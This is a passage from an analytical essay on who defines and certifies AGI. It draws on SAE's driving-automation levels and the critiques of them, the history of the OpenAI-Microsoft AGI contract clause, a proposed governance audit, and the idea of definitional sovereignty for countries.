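Designers can replace a test that developers have learned to beat, as ARC's designers did when they published a harder second version. Aguilera Briones praises them for announcing and explaining the change, but points out that nobody can directly compare scores from the two versions, which is also the drawback of a "living benchmark".

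### The levels of driving automation

Morris and colleagues modelled "Levels of AGI" partly on the levels of driving automation, so the history of those levels is some of the best available evidence of what a scale for AGI might do. The engineering association SAE International first published them in 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes six:

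- Level 0: the driver does everything.
- Level 1: the system controls either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the system controls both while the driver supervises.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving in some conditions, but a person must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving in some conditions and can stop safely by itself if something goes wrong.
- Level 5: the system can drive wherever a skilled human reasonably could.

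SAE International wanted its levels of driving automation to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". It explains that they are not a ranking, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. For example, a slow shuttle that never leaves a city centre can be Level 4.

Hopkins and Schwanen (2021), in *Talking about automated vehicles*, argue that the levels nevertheless have effects, some unintended. They think public discussion of automated vehicles has followed the logic of technical experts and neglected differences between places. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Hopkins and Schwanen also argue that the levels promote a single vision of future transport and help remove obstacles for the industry. The scale runs only from no automation to full automation, so it cannot represent a town's preference for better buses.

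One detail in the standard's history supports them. SAE International largely adopted an earlier scale from a German research institute but added Level 5. This made the scale more complete, and it also created an endpoint that is easy to mistake for a goal.

In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how people use the levels by holding a workshop with seven experts and looking at advertisements, news articles and owners' manuals. They found that people widely treat the levels as a ranking, despite SAE International's explanation. Some manufacturers advertise "L2+" systems, although the standard doesn't allow levels in between. Kim and colleagues also cite a survey in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before even a Level 3 car was on sale in Europe. The levels may be only part of the cause of this belief,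 since companies also give Level 2 systems names that include the word "pilot".

The levels seem to have less influence where details matter. Kim and colleagues found no mention of them in the manuals they checked for Level 2 systems. Manufacturers use the levels to discuss rough goals for a new car but then switch to specific features, and policymakers do the same when they write rules. The study is small, but it gives some support to the view that people should keep "AGI" for loose talk and base decisions on something more specific.

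The critique of the driving levels suggests that a disclaimer may not work. If drivers and advertisers ignored SAE International's statement that its levels are not a ranking, people will probably also ignore a committee's statement that its definition of AGI is only a convention.

It doesn't show that the levels changed what anyone built. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, five years before SAE International published the levels, so the goal of full automation can't have come from them. To find out whether the levels strengthened that goal, someone would need to know what the industry would have done without them.

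Some of the criticisms also don't apply to AGI. Kim and colleagues criticize the driving levels for combining what a system can do with what the human is responsible for. Morris and colleagues avoid much of this problem by putting autonomy on a separate scale. They also intended their performance levels as a ranking, so readers are right to place "Superhuman" above "Expert".

### Whether effects make a definition value-laden

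Someone who defends a definition as neutral could accept everything the critics say about its effects. When a government publishes a map of land that is likely to flood, house prices there may fall and builders may go elsewhere. The map is still a factual claim, and these effects are no reason to think it is wrong. The effects of publishing a definition are likewise separate from its contents and from how people apply it.

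This reply is a better defence of the definition than of the people who publish it. If a committee can foresee that companies will neglect whatever it leaves out, it has to decide whether that neglect is acceptable, which is a value judgement even if the definition contains none.

The lack of a standard also has effects. Aguilera Briones argues that while nobody fixes the meaning of "AGI", each company can promote the threshold that suits it. With the driving levels, a critic can at least point out that an "L2+" system is still Level 2 and needs a driver to supervise it. A fair assessment would therefore compare a standard's effects with those of the alternatives. Kim and colleagues admit that finding a clearly better set of driving levels is hard. They suggest replacing the numbers with names such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation", but readers could still take these names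 as steps towards full automation.

### A contract that needed a verdict

Money can depend on whether a system is an AGI. For years, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The software developer Willison (2026) collected the public statements about the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

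| Date | Test for AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | none made public except the charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023, according to press reports | the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | a definition in a private contract | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods until 2030 at the latest |
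| April 2026 | none in the published terms | nobody, as far as the published terms show | nothing in the published terms |

The charter's definition was a poor basis for a contract because it leaves so much open. The profit test was much more exact. Its figure came from the maximum return that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. This was a sensible contract term, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. Accountants could probably agree on whether OpenAI had made the money, though whether it had "the ability to generate" the profit is more open to argument.

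Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with the iPhone suggests that the $100 billion test lost nearly all connection with intelligence. The same system might make $100 billion without competitors but never come close to that in a price war.

An exact test would have left less to judgement, but it would still have mattered who applied it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that, before October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI. This arrangement was quick and cheap, but it left the decision to the company that stood to gain from a declaration.

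The panel was meant to solve this problem. Microsoft (2025) said that under the new terms, independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies also made the panel's verdict less important by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.

The panel could prevent OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but under the published terms it could not act if OpenAI never declared AGI. This limit would matter to anyone waiting for OpenAI to keep its promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity. Aguilera Briones adds that the public could not read the whole contract or appeal against the panel's decision.

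In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the published terms leave unclear why the companies made the change and whether the panel still has any function.

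A date is about as easy to apply as a criterion can be, because people can agree that it is 2032 without a theory of intelligence. The companies gained certainty but gave up any link between the payments and what the technology can do. The change is not strong evidence that AGI is unusable in contracts, because the companies may have had other reasons for it. For instance, OpenAI also became free to sell its products through other cloud providers.

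Dates also suit a commercial contract better than a law. Two companies may mainly need to know how long payments will last, but a legislature that wants to protect people from dangerous systems can't replace its threshold with a date, because it doesn't know when those systems will be built.

### Asking who wrote a definition and who gains

Aguilera Briones suggests examining any definition of AGI with a set of questions that he calls a governance audit:

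- Who wrote the criterion?
- Who gains from the verdict, whether in money, reputation or lighter regulation?
- Who certifies that a system has met it?
- Can outsiders check the verdict or appeal against it?
- Who may revise the criterion, and must they explain the change?

He records the answers separately from his ratings of the definitions and doesn't turn them into a score. He warns that an author who benefits from a definition may not have acted strategically, and that the definition may still be good. Google DeepMind's researchers had an interest in how people rated the company's chatbot Bard, for example, but they placed it at the "Emerging" level.

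The audit is most useful for showing that the jobs can be split among different people. In the October 2025 contract, outsiders gained a role in certification, but the two companies kept the power to revise the terms. Aguilera Briones also compares two safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's policy, the company's leaders make the final decisions with advice from an internal group, and the company publishes its reasons for changes. Anthropic also certifies itself, but it publishes risk reports and a list of changes, and it says it aims to have independent reviews. The designers of ARC keep control of its tasks, but anyone can enter the competition.

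The main candidates for setting a standard are good at different jobs. A laboratory knows its systems well and can quickly repair a faulty test, but it shouldn't be the only judge of its own systems.

An independent body is better placed to maintain a standard that rival companies will use. SAE International says that its experts take part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. But a body can be independent of each company without being independent of the industry. One of the principles behind SAE's levels of driving automation was that they should be consistent with current industry practice, which suits companies more than it suits anyone who thinks that practice should change.

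Expert panels are good at judging difficult cases, especially if they publish their reasons. Somebody has to appoint them, though, and a panel that applies someone else's definition can't correct that definition's omissions. Public participation, which Alexandrova and Fabian recommend for measures close to policy, helps more with deciding what a definition should cover than with running the tests.

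When governments regulate buildings, engineers draft the rules, elected officials adopt them, and an inspector who doesn't work for the builder checks the building. A standard for AGI could work similarly, with a public body choosing which abilities count, specialists designing the tests, and independent testers certifying the results.

The drawback is that a careful process is slow. Nearly three years passed between the 2018 and 2021 versions of the driving levels, whereas Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 only months after other models had scored almost nothing. A careful process could produce a standard for systems that nobody uses any more. It would probably work better for choosing which abilities to test, since those can stay the same for years, than for choosing individual test questions.

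### Definitional sovereignty

Most countries have little influence over these definitions and measures. Aguilera Briones calls these countries "definition-takers" because they buy and regulate AI using categories that others wrote. By his figures, 19 Latin American countries produce about 6.6 per cent of global output but receive about 1.12 per cent of global AI investment. He argues that a country that measures its progress with a foreign index may spend public money to close a gap that somebody else defined.

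His remedy is definitional sovereignty, a country's capacity to set, contest and certify the criterion for a disputed category of technology through institutions that answer to its own public. That accountability is essential. If a government took the definition of AGI from a foreign laboratory and gave it to an unaccountable ministry or a favoured local company, the same problem would remain.

A country could help write an international definition instead of writing its own, or adopt a foreign one while keeping enough expertise to challenge it and refuse revisions. Aguilera Briones thinks the last option is realistic for poorer countries because analysts cost much less than computing power.

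If every country revised the definition of AGI, a system might qualify in Mexico and not in Brazil, and companies and regulators would lose their common language. Aguilera Briones replies to this objection that he opposes only adopting a standard without being able to question it. This is reasonable, but the ability to refuse a revision is useful only if countries sometimes use it, and each refusal makes international comparisons harder.

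His evidence that investment is unequally distributed is also stronger than his evidence that imported definitions cause harm. He doesn't show that a Latin American government made a worse decision because it used a foreign definition of AGI. He applies his audit to himself and acknowledges that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his ideas.

The disadvantage of refusing a revision would depend on how the definition was used. Suppose a regulator adopted the ten domains of the Hendrycks score, and a later version dropped long-term memory. The regulator could keep using the old version to decide which systems may manage patients' care, because forgetting is dangerous there, and also publish results on the new version so that other countries could compare them with their own.
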